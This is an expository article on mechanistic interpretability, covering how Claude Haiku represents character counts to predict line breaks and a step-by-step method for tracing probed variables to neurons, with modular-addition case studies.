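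A linear probe can read a count accurately even when the model represents that count along a curve. On an ideal helix with points (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), n), a probe can recover n perfectly from the third coordinate and ignore the other two. A high R² therefore shows that some direction tracks the count, but it doesn't rule out others, and a later head may depend on the directions that the probe ignored. The fit is also less precise than a high R² suggests. Another set of probes, trained to pick the exact count out of 150 options, had a root mean square error of 5 characters, and a single character can decide whether a word fits.

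The researchers had first found parts of the curve with a sparse dictionary, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as sums of a few features from a list of 10 million. Ten of these features respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count increases. At most counts, two features are active at once. Together, the ten reproduce the average curve closely, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with similar ranges, though some of these also depended on the line width. The similarity is some evidence that the features are not an accident of one dictionary.

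Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for a curved code. The first is the comparison problem above, since two numbers stored along single directions can only be multiplied. The second is that keeping 150 counts distinct along a single ray would require very long vectors for the high counts, and the normalisation before each block would remove much of the difference in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions. Fitting 150 directions into six dimensions causes ringing, which appears in the probes, the features and the averages.

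### How heads build the count

The count has to come from the lengths of the tokens, which the embeddings already encode. In the paper's toy version, each token since the last newline gets a small fixed attention weight α, and the newline gets the rest. The newline adds nothing to the head's output, and every other token adds its length, multiplied by α, along one direction. The output is therefore proportional to the count. With α = 0.02 and tokens of 4, 7 and 5 characters, it is 0.02 × 16 = 0.32. This works for up to 50 tokens, when the newline's weight reaches zero.

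Haiku's heads are cruder, and the model combines several of them. One head in the first layer attends mostly to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output promotes counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. After that, its output indicates a count of about 40 by default, the typical length of eight tokens, and a lower count if the tokens are short or a higher one if they are long. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different distances from it. The output of each first-layer head lies close to a ray, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added. Five heads in the first layer give an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers give 0.97.

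### Comparing the count with the line width

Newline tokens also encode the width of the line they end. A few "boundary heads" compare the current count with this width. To see how, Gurnee and colleagues took one probe vector for each count and one for each width. In the residual stream, each count's vector is most similar to the vector for the equal width, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform the vectors, the best matches have a cosine similarity of almost 1, and each count matches a slightly greater width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

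The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. Because the match depends on a difference, one head works for every line width. The comparison happens inside the head, whereas in the circuit that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen, a head only moved a number to another position, where MLP neurons did the comparison.

Such a rotation requires a single linear map that moves every point further along the curve at once. Most bent curves don't allow this, but a code made of Fourier features does. Haiku's curve is close to such a code, since Fourier components explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of PCA components, which explain the most variance possible. The match can't be exact, because Haiku's code becomes coarser at higher counts.

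One boundary head would leave the number of remaining characters ambiguous. The output of the first one is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. As in the two-position switch, the output of a single head stays close to a line, so if the attention rises and then falls, the output returns along the same path. Haiku uses three heads in one layer with different offsets:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining over which its output varies most |
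|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Their sum follows a curve in two dimensions, with different numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in that code. Similar sets of about three heads appear in several other layers.

### From the space left to a newline

The last step compares the space left with the length of the next word. At about 90% of the model's depth, Gurnee and colleagues again averaged the activations, this time for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If both numbers increased along the same direction, 3 characters left with a 5-character word would look the same as 5 left with a 3-character word. When the subspaces are perpendicular, a later component can subtract one reading from the other,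 and a plane separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

On real text, the plane fitted to the averages predicted whether a newline should come next with an AUC of 0.91. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions. Others arise because the classifier used the length of the true next word, whereas Haiku can use only its own prediction.

The plane makes the decision easy to read, but another part of the model has to make it. The softmax over the vocabulary at the end of the model could do so, since it turns a difference between two token scores into a switch, as the softmax in an attention head does. The dictionary also contains "break predictor" features, which are active only if the likely next word is too long for the line. In the aluminum example, one of these influenced the prediction more than any other feature, and its two main inputs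 were a feature for the word "aluminum" and one for the approaching boundary. But every dictionary feature applies its own threshold to a linear reading of the stream, so a break predictor, like the probe for n > 50, does not prove that Haiku's own neurons have a threshold there.

### Ablation, patching and a deliberate illusion

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count subspace by zeroing it in one early layer and, as a baseline, zeroing random subspaces of the same size. Zeroing the count subspace had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a newline. A subspace found by PCA can also contain unrelated features, which would make the effect of ablation hard to interpret. The researchers considered this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, and the narrow effect on newlines supports their view.

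They then changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. In three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters from the last token and added the average for another count, then shifted the token before it to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part altered where the model broke the line. Both tests gave similar results on the two-dimensional code for remaining characters.

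Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@", after which it makes sense to start a new line count. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that the marker would disturb the count in ordinary prose too. To test this, they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads put part of their attention on the marker, and the model failed to predict the newline.

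Any unusual insertion might change the prediction, so the researchers tried 180 different two-character strings in the same places. The newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt, and it remained the top prediction with most of the strings. A few strings lowered its probability sharply, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower the probability more. This is only a correlation on a single prompt, but the researchers chose "@@" based on what they knew about the heads, before they saw its effect, so the result is stronger evidence than a failure found by trial and error. The marker also misled Haiku when they asked it directly which of two texts was shorter.

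### Evidence from open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other groups can look for the mechanism only in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) examines the first half of the mechanism, how models represent character position. Accuracy at predicting newlines depended more on model family than on size. GPT-2 XL got 19.7% right, while the smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%, which may reflect how much wrapped text each had seen in training. The best linear probe for position reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.36 in GPT-2. R² always peaked after the first two layers, unlike in Haiku. In the stronger models, three components held at least 93.9% of the variance, and some dictionary features peaked at middle positions, including one in Llama-3.1-8B near character 62.

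The helix in these plots is weak evidence by itself for a circular code. PCA tends to produce waves that match the sampled range whenever neighbouring positions have similar activations, and these curves make about one turn in 155 characters, close to the 150-character length of the test lines. In Haiku, the evidence that the model uses the curve comes from the heads that rotate it, and T-Tech did not examine any heads.

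Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added causal tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's line breaks missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average. Removing the three main dimensions of the count in layer 5 made this much worse, but removing three random dimensions did not. Fine-tuning the model on the correct newlines reduced the average miss to 4.6 characters. Fine-tuning it to move its layer-5 activations closer to an ideal helix, with no reward for correct output, still reduced the miss to 7.3.

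But copying the improved helix from either fine-tuned model into the original reduced the average miss only to 12.9. The original model depends on these dimensions, but cleaning them up does little by itself, so the training must have helped mainly by changing something else. A correct description of where a model represents a count can therefore omit much of what limits its performance.

Some evidence suggests that models also compare a position with a target in this way outside line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) describe a "countdown subcircuit" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that tracks how many tokens remain before a goal. They isolated it on sentences of a fixed length and report the same geometric pattern as in earlier work on a frontier model. They also found that the model uses it in other tasks, including some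 where it must infer the goal from context.

### What the study leaves open

The largest gap in the account of Haiku is the MLP layers, which Gurnee and colleagues left out of their explanation of how the model builds the count because attention affected the count four times as much. A quarter of attention's effect is still a lot when one character matters, and researchers had already found MLP neurons in other models that track a token's position. The omission also weakens the argument that several heads must build the curve together. A head can't add curvature that its inputs lack while its weights are fixed, but the argument also assumes that the MLP layers add none. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't trace the final decision to individual neurons, as Hindupur and colleagues did in Qwen.

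Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line or an average that favours recent ones. They did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its own count, or what it does when several plausible next words have different lengths. Haiku doesn't seem to use the natural method of moving the probability of every word that is too long to the newline, since its predictions at the end of a line differ a good deal from those for the same text without newlines.

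The method also depends on knowing which variable to look for. The researchers could average activations by character count only because they could compute the count for every token. Their first attempt, with probes and patching alone, made little progress. They had not separated the current count from the line width, did not expect the width to appear only on newline tokens, and began with one-dimensional probes. They found the right variables with the help of dictionary features, but dozens of these features were vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could not tell them apart until they tested them on text with known line widths.

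For a concept that nobody can measure this way, a researcher would have to find the curve first and then work out what it means. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) starts to do this by grouping dictionary features according to statistical links between their activations. The grouping recovered known curves for test concepts such as colours, days and temperatures, and also found new ones. A person still has to decide what a new curve represents before testing which heads or neurons compute with it.

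## From a probe to the neurons: the combined procedure

To explain line breaking, researchers had to find the character count, show that Haiku used it, and trace it into the weights of particular attention heads. Explaining MLP neurons takes similar evidence and a little more. The researcher finds a linear code for a variable, tests whether the model uses that code, looks for neurons that write to it or read from it, fits a function to each neuron, and then runs the model with the fitted functions in place of the real ones. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) together cover all five steps for addition. Each step is prone to a particular error, and the later steps can fail to reveal an error made early on.

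### Step 1: find a linear code for a variable

The researcher names a variable with a definite value for every input, such as a number in the prompt, and picks a layer and a token position. For a number, least squares fits the linear probe w·h + b. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a comment is toxic, a logistic probe predicts the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

and training raises the probability of the correct labels. A penalty on the size of w discourages overfitting. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical recipe: one penalised logistic classifier per layer, with 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing.

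A variable that repeats needs two probes for each period T. Feucht and colleagues trained them on the sum n of two numbers:

w_cos·h + b_cos ≈ cos(2πn/T)

w_sin·h + b_sin ≈ sin(2πn/T)

The two readings give an angle, which determines n up to multiples of T. With T = 10, for example, an angle of 108° means that n ends in 3.

At T = 2 the sine is zero for every whole number, so only the cosine carries information, which is whether n is even. A good fit is harder to interpret when the period is long. For numbers from 0 to 100, the cosine with T = 200 falls from 1 to −1 in nearly a straight line, so a linear probe could explain over 98% of its variance even if the model stored n along a single direction. The sine rises and then falls over that range, so a good fit to the sine is much better evidence for a circle.

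Overfitting is the most common error. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe has enough weights to fit almost any labels, even random ones, on 4,097 examples. If every prompt contains a number from 0 to 99, the probe can memorize a separate answer for each number, and testing it on new sentences with the same numbers won't reveal this. The test set has to contain numbers that are absent from the training set.

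Control tasks offer another check. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on labels that have nothing to do with the property. For part-of-speech tagging, the control gives each distinct word a random tag. Barez and colleagues state the resulting score as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

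A probe with 95% on the real tags and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy may owe a lot to memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than MLP probes of similar accuracy on this task. For numerical variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values and uses a ratio:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the shuffled task)

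This is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than its control.

The control has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

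Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only about 20 points less than on the real ones. It therefore ranked last on selectivity, although the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The control gives each word a fixed random tag, so even random tags are easier to learn from a representation that stores which word it is.

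The same overlap makes probes hard to interpret on real tasks. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the word itself, since the word largely determines the category. The paper proposes reversing the regression with an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from several candidate variables and compares their contributions. For numbers, these variables would include both the value and the number of digits, because the two rise together.

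### Learning the subspace from interventions

A probe looks for directions that predict a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that changes the model's output in the way a change in the variable should. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm for the task, such as "answer = starting month + offset". DAS then takes an original prompt and a counterfactual one, with activations h_o and h_c, and patches the original:

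h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The k columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and Rᵀh gives the coordinates of an activation h within it. The patch replaces the original activation's coordinates with the counterfactual's and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts R until the patched model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

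If the variable is the starting month, patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months after October. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the patch produces the predicted answer.

Feucht and colleagues repeated the search after every attention and MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the starting month worked on nearly every pair just before the MLP in layer 18, but accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower just after it. This drop suggests that the MLP has combined the month with something else, so its neurons are the ones to examine. The researcher also has to choose k, the number of dimensions. Feucht and colleagues tried up to 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition, and the largest usually did best.

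### Step 2: test whether the model uses the code

Models encode a lot of information that they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) includes a synthetic task in which one property of the input is random noise, unrelated to the correct answer. Probes still recovered that property well above chance.

The opposite case, in which useful information does not affect the answer, is harder to interpret. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials where a model chose the wrong one of about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer still picked the right one 73.9% of the time, so the information was present. It may have reached the output scores but been too weak to change the answer, rather than being lost in the last step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example of how this can happen. Let the correct answer Z be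 0 or 1, and let the model give answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0, even though Z can be calculated exactly from that score.

Probe accuracy can also be low where the effect on the answer is large. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects. Patching the object tokens there flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction.

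So the code needs a causal test. Ablation removes the subspace:

h′ = h − RRᵀ(h − m)

Here m is the average activation, or zero for zero-ablation. Amnesic probing, a method from 2021, removes the information that a probe finds and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that this method showed that a property's probe accuracy need not match its importance for the task. As in the Haiku study, a fair test also removes random subspaces of the same size for comparison.

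Patching uses the DAS formula, whether R comes from DAS or from a set of probes. Steering needs no second prompt, because it sets the reading to a chosen value t:

h′ = h + (t − w·h) w/‖w‖²

The probe's output on h′, before adding its bias, is then exactly t. For a Fourier feature, the targets are the cosine and sine of the desired angle, multiplied by a radius. The usual error is to make too large a change. Feucht and colleagues used a radius ten times the natural one, and they take the need for this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. Their probes came from addition problems but also steered answers about months, weekdays and hours. This partly makes up for the weakness, since a probe that had merely picked up a quirk of the addition prompts would be unlikely to work on those other questions.

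### Patches that succeed for the wrong reason

DAS searches only linear subspaces, and this restriction matters. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function to map the activations to new coordinates before the patch. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such maps can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The hidden state usually preserves all the information in the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the desired answer itself and supply a state that produces it.

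Their experiments show that this problem also occurs in practice. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With a flexible nonlinear map, the patches reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't address whether such a map can be learned from limited data or works on new inputs, so strict tests on new kinds of prompt still help. But a perfect score from an unrestricted map means very little by itself. Researchers had the same argument earlier about powerful probes and never fully settled it.

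Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a patch can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. A case with two coordinates is enough to see how. Let the first coordinate encode the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let the second control the verb, which is plural if the coordinate is positive and singular otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is −0.5 for both:

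man = (−1, −0.5), woman = (1, −0.5)

Suppose we now patch along the diagonal, r = (1, 1)/√2, from "woman" into "man". The two states differ by √2 along r, so the patch adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), which makes the verb plural. The reverse patch gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Gender therefore seems to control the verb, although it has no influence on the verb in this model.

In this example, the patch can shift the second coordinate by at most half the gap in the first, but a general linear map can amplify the shift by any factor. The paper proves that if the inputs are well separated along one direction and another direction steers the output, some invertible linear map will pass the test, even if the two directions are perpendicular and unrelated.

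Unlike the gender example, a second case looks plausible. A model that adds 27 and 64 might store a "carry the one" variable. If it does, patching in that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary DAS failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional subspace that steered the answers as predicted. However, removing this subspace lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. The small drop is strong evidence that the model adds without this subspace, but not proof, because later layers can compensate for the removal.

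The researchers also moved activations to points throughout the subspace and recorded how the output changed. The direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, the two directions could coincide. A convincing case therefore needs a successful patch, damage from ablation, and a check that inputs differ along the direction that changes the output.

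In 2024, Makelov and colleagues called a similar effect an interpretability illusion, because the direction that separated the inputs did not affect the output by itself. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine code can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore. Ablation doesn't settle every such case, but with it, no one would have accepted the carry variable based on the patch.

### Step 3: find the neurons that write and read

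Comparing a neuron's weights with a feature's direction sounds straightforward, but a feature has two directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation is the familiar weighted sum, with a representation vector a_i for each feature:

h = Σ_i z_i a_i

Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is a probe vector b_i whose dot product with h is close to z_i. This requires more dimensions than recovering the features with a nonlinear decoder. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, rather than roughly in proportion to it.

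A feature's probe vector and representation vector can point in quite different directions, because the probe vector also has to cancel other features. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6). The probe for "cat" must have a dot product of 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second, so it is (1, −1.33). A neuron that writes only "cat" therefore has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe. A neuron that writes the probe vector has a cosine of 1, but for each unit of activation it adds 2.8 units of "cat" and removes 2.2 units of "happy".

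The probe vector b is the one to compare with a neuron's write direction v, because b·v is the change in the probe's reading per unit of the neuron's activation. For the neuron's read direction, the comparison is with the feature's representation vector, because their dot product is the change in preactivation per unit of the feature. An encoding probe estimates representation vectors directly. For a yes-or-no property, the difference between the two class averages is a simple estimate of the representation vector if the classes are otherwise alike.

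When the code fills a subspace, the score is the share of the write direction's length that lies inside it:

share = ‖Rᵀv‖/‖v‖

A random direction also has some share. If the residual stream has d dimensions and the subspace has k, each dimension holds 1/d of the squared length on average, so the squared share averages k/d and the typical share is √(k/d). For k = 16 and d = 4,096, that is √(1/256), or about 0.06. The highest score in a layer will be larger, simply because there are many neurons. These are the values for random directions in a layer the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, which has 14,336 neurons:

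| Dimensions in the subspace | Typical share | Approximate highest share in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.11 |

Feucht and colleagues set their threshold at 0.4, which left 28 neurons for addition. This threshold is far above chance, but a neuron that just meets it has only 0.4² = 16% of its squared length inside the subspace. The other 84% may serve a different purpose.

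The chance level assumes that weights are equally likely to point in any direction, but trained weights are not. A more realistic baseline is the distribution of scores over all neurons in the layer, or the scores for probes of unrelated variables. Searching over many codes also raises the chance level. A single Fourier plane has k = 2 and a typical share of 0.022, but the best of 149 independent planes, one for each period from 2 to 150, would reach about 0.05. Feucht and colleagues looked for each neuron's best match among these periods and used the average over all neurons in the layer as a baseline.

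Neither score takes account of how active the neuron is. A perfectly aligned neuron that never activates contributes nothing, and a hundred neurons that each add 0.1 to a reading matter as much as ten that each add 1. The layer's exact contribution to a probe's reading is a sum over neurons:

b·y = Σ_i m_i (b·v_i)

Here y is the layer's output without its bias, and m_i is the activation of neuron i. Computing this on real prompts shows how much of the reading the chosen neurons account for and, unlike the share in a subspace, keeps the sign.

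Before comparing the probe direction with a neuron's read direction, the researcher has to fold the normalisation weights into the read direction. For a gated neuron, the researcher has to check both the gate and the linear input. The probe direction should come from just before the layer when looking for neurons that read the variable, and from just after it when looking for neurons that write it, because a model can store the same variable differently in different layers.

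The other option is to measure each neuron's effect on the answer. Patching them one at a time is exact but slow. Kantamneni and Tegmark faced over 440,000 neurons in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients:

effect_i ≈ (m_i in the clean run − m_i in the corrupted run) × ∂L/∂m_i

L is a measure of the answer, such as the score of the correct token. The gradient gives a straight-line approximation of a patch's effect on L, so it can fail for the functions of most interest here. If a later part of the model applies a sharp threshold, its output is flat on both sides and the gradient is near zero, even though a full patch would carry the value across the threshold. Running the exact patch on the few hundred top-ranked neurons would catch false positives but would still miss any neuron that the gradient ranked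 too low.

*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) ranks neurons in GPT-2 large by how much zeroing each neuron's write direction changes the probability of words for a concept. To save time, it averages the last-layer activations of many example sentences and runs the model once per neuron on that average. The model never receives such an average as input in normal use, so the ranking may not hold for real text. Measuring word probabilities also favours neurons that promote vocabulary over those that pass an intermediate result to a later layer.

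### Step 4: plot each neuron and fit a function

The next step is to plot each neuron's preactivation and activation against the variable. Comparing the two plots shows where the nonlinearity arises. The preactivation is linear in the residual stream, so if it curves when plotted against the variable, the curve was already in the stream, either in how the model represents the variable or in something else that varies with it. Any further bend in the activation comes from the neuron itself. For a gated neuron, the gate and the linear input need separate plots, because their product can hide which one follows the variable.

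Because a tuning curve averages over prompts, it can make a neuron appear to compute something it does not. For example, suppose a neuron's activation equals a, the first number in a + b. If a and b both run from 1 to 100, the average of a over all prompts with the sum s is s/2. The neuron's tuning curve for the sum is therefore a straight line, although its activation does not depend on b. A grid with a on one axis and b on the other reveals this, because the activation is constant along the b axis. Feucht and colleagues used grids like this, with starting times or months as rows and offsets as columns.

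The averaging also makes fits look better than they are. Suppose the tuning curve has a variance of 1 across the values of n, and the context adds another variance of 1 from prompt to prompt. A function that matches the curve exactly explains all the variance in the averages but only half the variance across individual prompts. The second figure is the one to report, because the model computes on single prompts.

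For a neuron with a threshold, the natural candidate is the model's own activation function applied to a line, σ(wn + c). Kantamneni and Tegmark needed a richer form for GPT-J, whose preactivations were periodic in the two numbers and in their sum. They fitted

Σ_t [c_t t + Σ_T c_(T,t) cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T)]

where t runs over a, b and a + b, and T over 2, 5, 10 and 100. That gives 27 adjustable parameters for a neuron's values on up to 10,000 prompts.

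It helps to choose the form of the function before fitting it, because a flexible function can fit almost any data. For example, a constant plus sines and cosines of 50 well-chosen periods can match any 100 values exactly. The basic check is again to test the fit on held-out numbers. On a grid, this means holding out whole rows and columns, since scattered missing cells are easy to fill in from their neighbours. The function should also fit better than an alternative of similar size, such as a polynomial, and should fit poorly when the numbers are shuffled. Kantamneni and Tegmark made both comparisons for the helices they fitted to the number codes, and a helix trained on shuffled numbers had no causal effect.

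### Step 5: put the function in place of the neuron

Before replacing any neuron, the researcher needs to know whether the chosen set matters. Removing the set tests whether it is necessary, and removing the other neurons tests whether it is sufficient. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed their 28 neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they zeroed all the other neurons in that layer instead, it fell only to 86%. The model therefore depends heavily on the 28 neurons for addition and, with every other layer intact, needs little from the rest of this layer.

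Both tests can give misleading results. Ablation can hide a neuron's role when other parts of the model compensate, and it can make a neuron look necessary when it isn't, because later layers receive activations they never normally receive. Ablating an equal number of other neurons with similar activity controls for the second problem. Neither test shows that every neuron in the set matters, since adding a few useless neurons to the set would change neither result. Showing that requires removing neurons from the set, singly or in groups.

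The threshold from step 3 also affects the outcome. Most of the fall to 86% came from problems in which both numbers were large, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded neurons with long periods. Repeating the test at several thresholds would show whether accuracy levels off or keeps rising as the set of neurons grows.

Results also depend on the choice of prompts. In the months task, the starting month is at most 12 and the offset at most 24, so the sum never exceeds 36. Long periods had little causal effect in this task, so a researcher who tested only months might have concluded that the model doesn't use long periods.

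The last test replaces each neuron's preactivation with the value of its fitted function and sets all other neurons to their averages. The model still applies its own nonlinearity and write directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with the top 1% of GPT-J's neurons, and the fitted functions gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real preactivations. To interpret such a figure, one also needs the accuracy with every neuron ablated:

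share recovered = (accuracy with fits − accuracy with all ablated)/(accuracy with real values − accuracy with all ablated)

If these accuracies are 80%, 20% and 95%, the fits recover 60 of 75 percentage points, or 80%. Dividing 80% by 95% would give 84% and credit the fits with answers that the model gets right without the neurons.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show how the model gets from a and b to a + b. The fitted formula includes terms in a + b, and the researcher computes that sum and supplies it to every neuron that needs it. In the real model, earlier neurons have to produce the sum before later ones can use it. The test therefore shows only that the functions describe what each neuron receives. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the computation of the sum. Finding it requires deriving each neuron's output from the separate codes for a and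 b and showing that the outputs add up to the code for a + b.

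## Modular addition: a complete account of one MLP layer

Researchers have worked out, neuron by neuron, how one MLP layer computes a sum from separate codes for two numbers, a and b. The layer belongs to a small transformer trained on modular addition, (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so (10 + 3) mod 12 = 1. The model reads a and b and scores every possible answer c from 0 to p − 1. The task became popular because small networks often show grokking on it, which means they memorise their training examples first and suddenly start to generalise much later.

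### Clock and pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113. It stored each number n as a few Fourier features (cos kn, sin kn), where k = 2πf/p and the frequency f is a whole number. The model then multiplied the features of a and b to get the features of the sum, using identities such as

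cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

The score for c was a sum of terms cos(k(a + b − c)), one per frequency. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. This is called the "clock" algorithm because it adds two angles on a dial.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm in models with p = 59 and fixed attention weights. Such a model can only average the two codes. With s = k(a + b)/2 and u = k(a − b)/2, the average is

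½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos(u) · (cos s, sin s)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre of the circle whose angle s depends only on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends only on the difference. All pairs with the same sum mod p fall on the same line, and the lines cut the disc into slices, hence "pizza". The MLP still has to double the angle, from s to 2s = k(a + b). The scores then have the form

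|cos u| · cos(k(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding at a time, this formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Neither paper explained how the trained MLP performed its part of the computation. Zhong and colleagues suggested one way to double an angle: |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. But their trained networks used a more complicated method, and the team confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input. The circular code isn't inevitable, since only 34% of their one-layer transformers, trained with various widths and amounts of attention, had circular embeddings.

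### One neuron, two phases

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied the pizza models in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). Theirs also had p = 59 and constant attention, with 512 ReLU neurons, and answered all 3,481 pairs correctly. In most of the models they trained, the skip connection around the MLP accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the scores, so the neurons had to produce nearly all of it.

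Their main model used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the preactivation and over 98% of the variance in the output weights, here the neuron's direct effect on each score. The two frequencies were almost always the same. Apart from its scale, a neuron is therefore described by one frequency and two phases, an input phase φ and an output phase ψ:

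preactivation = cos(u) · cos(s + φ)

effect on the score of c = cos(kc + ψ)

Plotting one phase against the other showed that ψ was almost exactly 2φ, with an R² above 0.99 for frequency 12. The input phases of that frequency's neurons were spread around the whole circle.

The neurons compute the sum only together, because a single neuron of this kind gives a poor answer. With φ = 0, it is inactive for half of all angles s, and when it is active, it favours the same values of c whatever the sum is.

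### From a sum over neurons to an integral

ReLU(rx) = r ReLU(x) for any positive r, so the size of cos u can be taken outside. What remains for one frequency is a weighted sum of ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) over the neurons. If their phases cover the circle, this sum approximates an integral, just as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Yip and colleagues showed that

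∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − kc)

where φ runs over a full turn. Since 2s = k(a + b), the right-hand side is the required cos(k(a + b − c)), times 2/3.

To derive the 2/3, let θ = s + φ and δ = 2s − kc. The second factor becomes

cos(2θ − δ) = cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ

ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine term integrates to zero. ReLU(cos θ) is also zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2. That leaves

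cos δ · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ from −π/2 to π/2

Writing cos 2θ as 1 − 2 sin²θ makes the integral easy, because cos θ is the derivative of sin θ. The antiderivative is sin θ − (2/3) sin³θ, which is 1/3 at the upper limit and −1/3 at the lower one, so the integral is 2/3.

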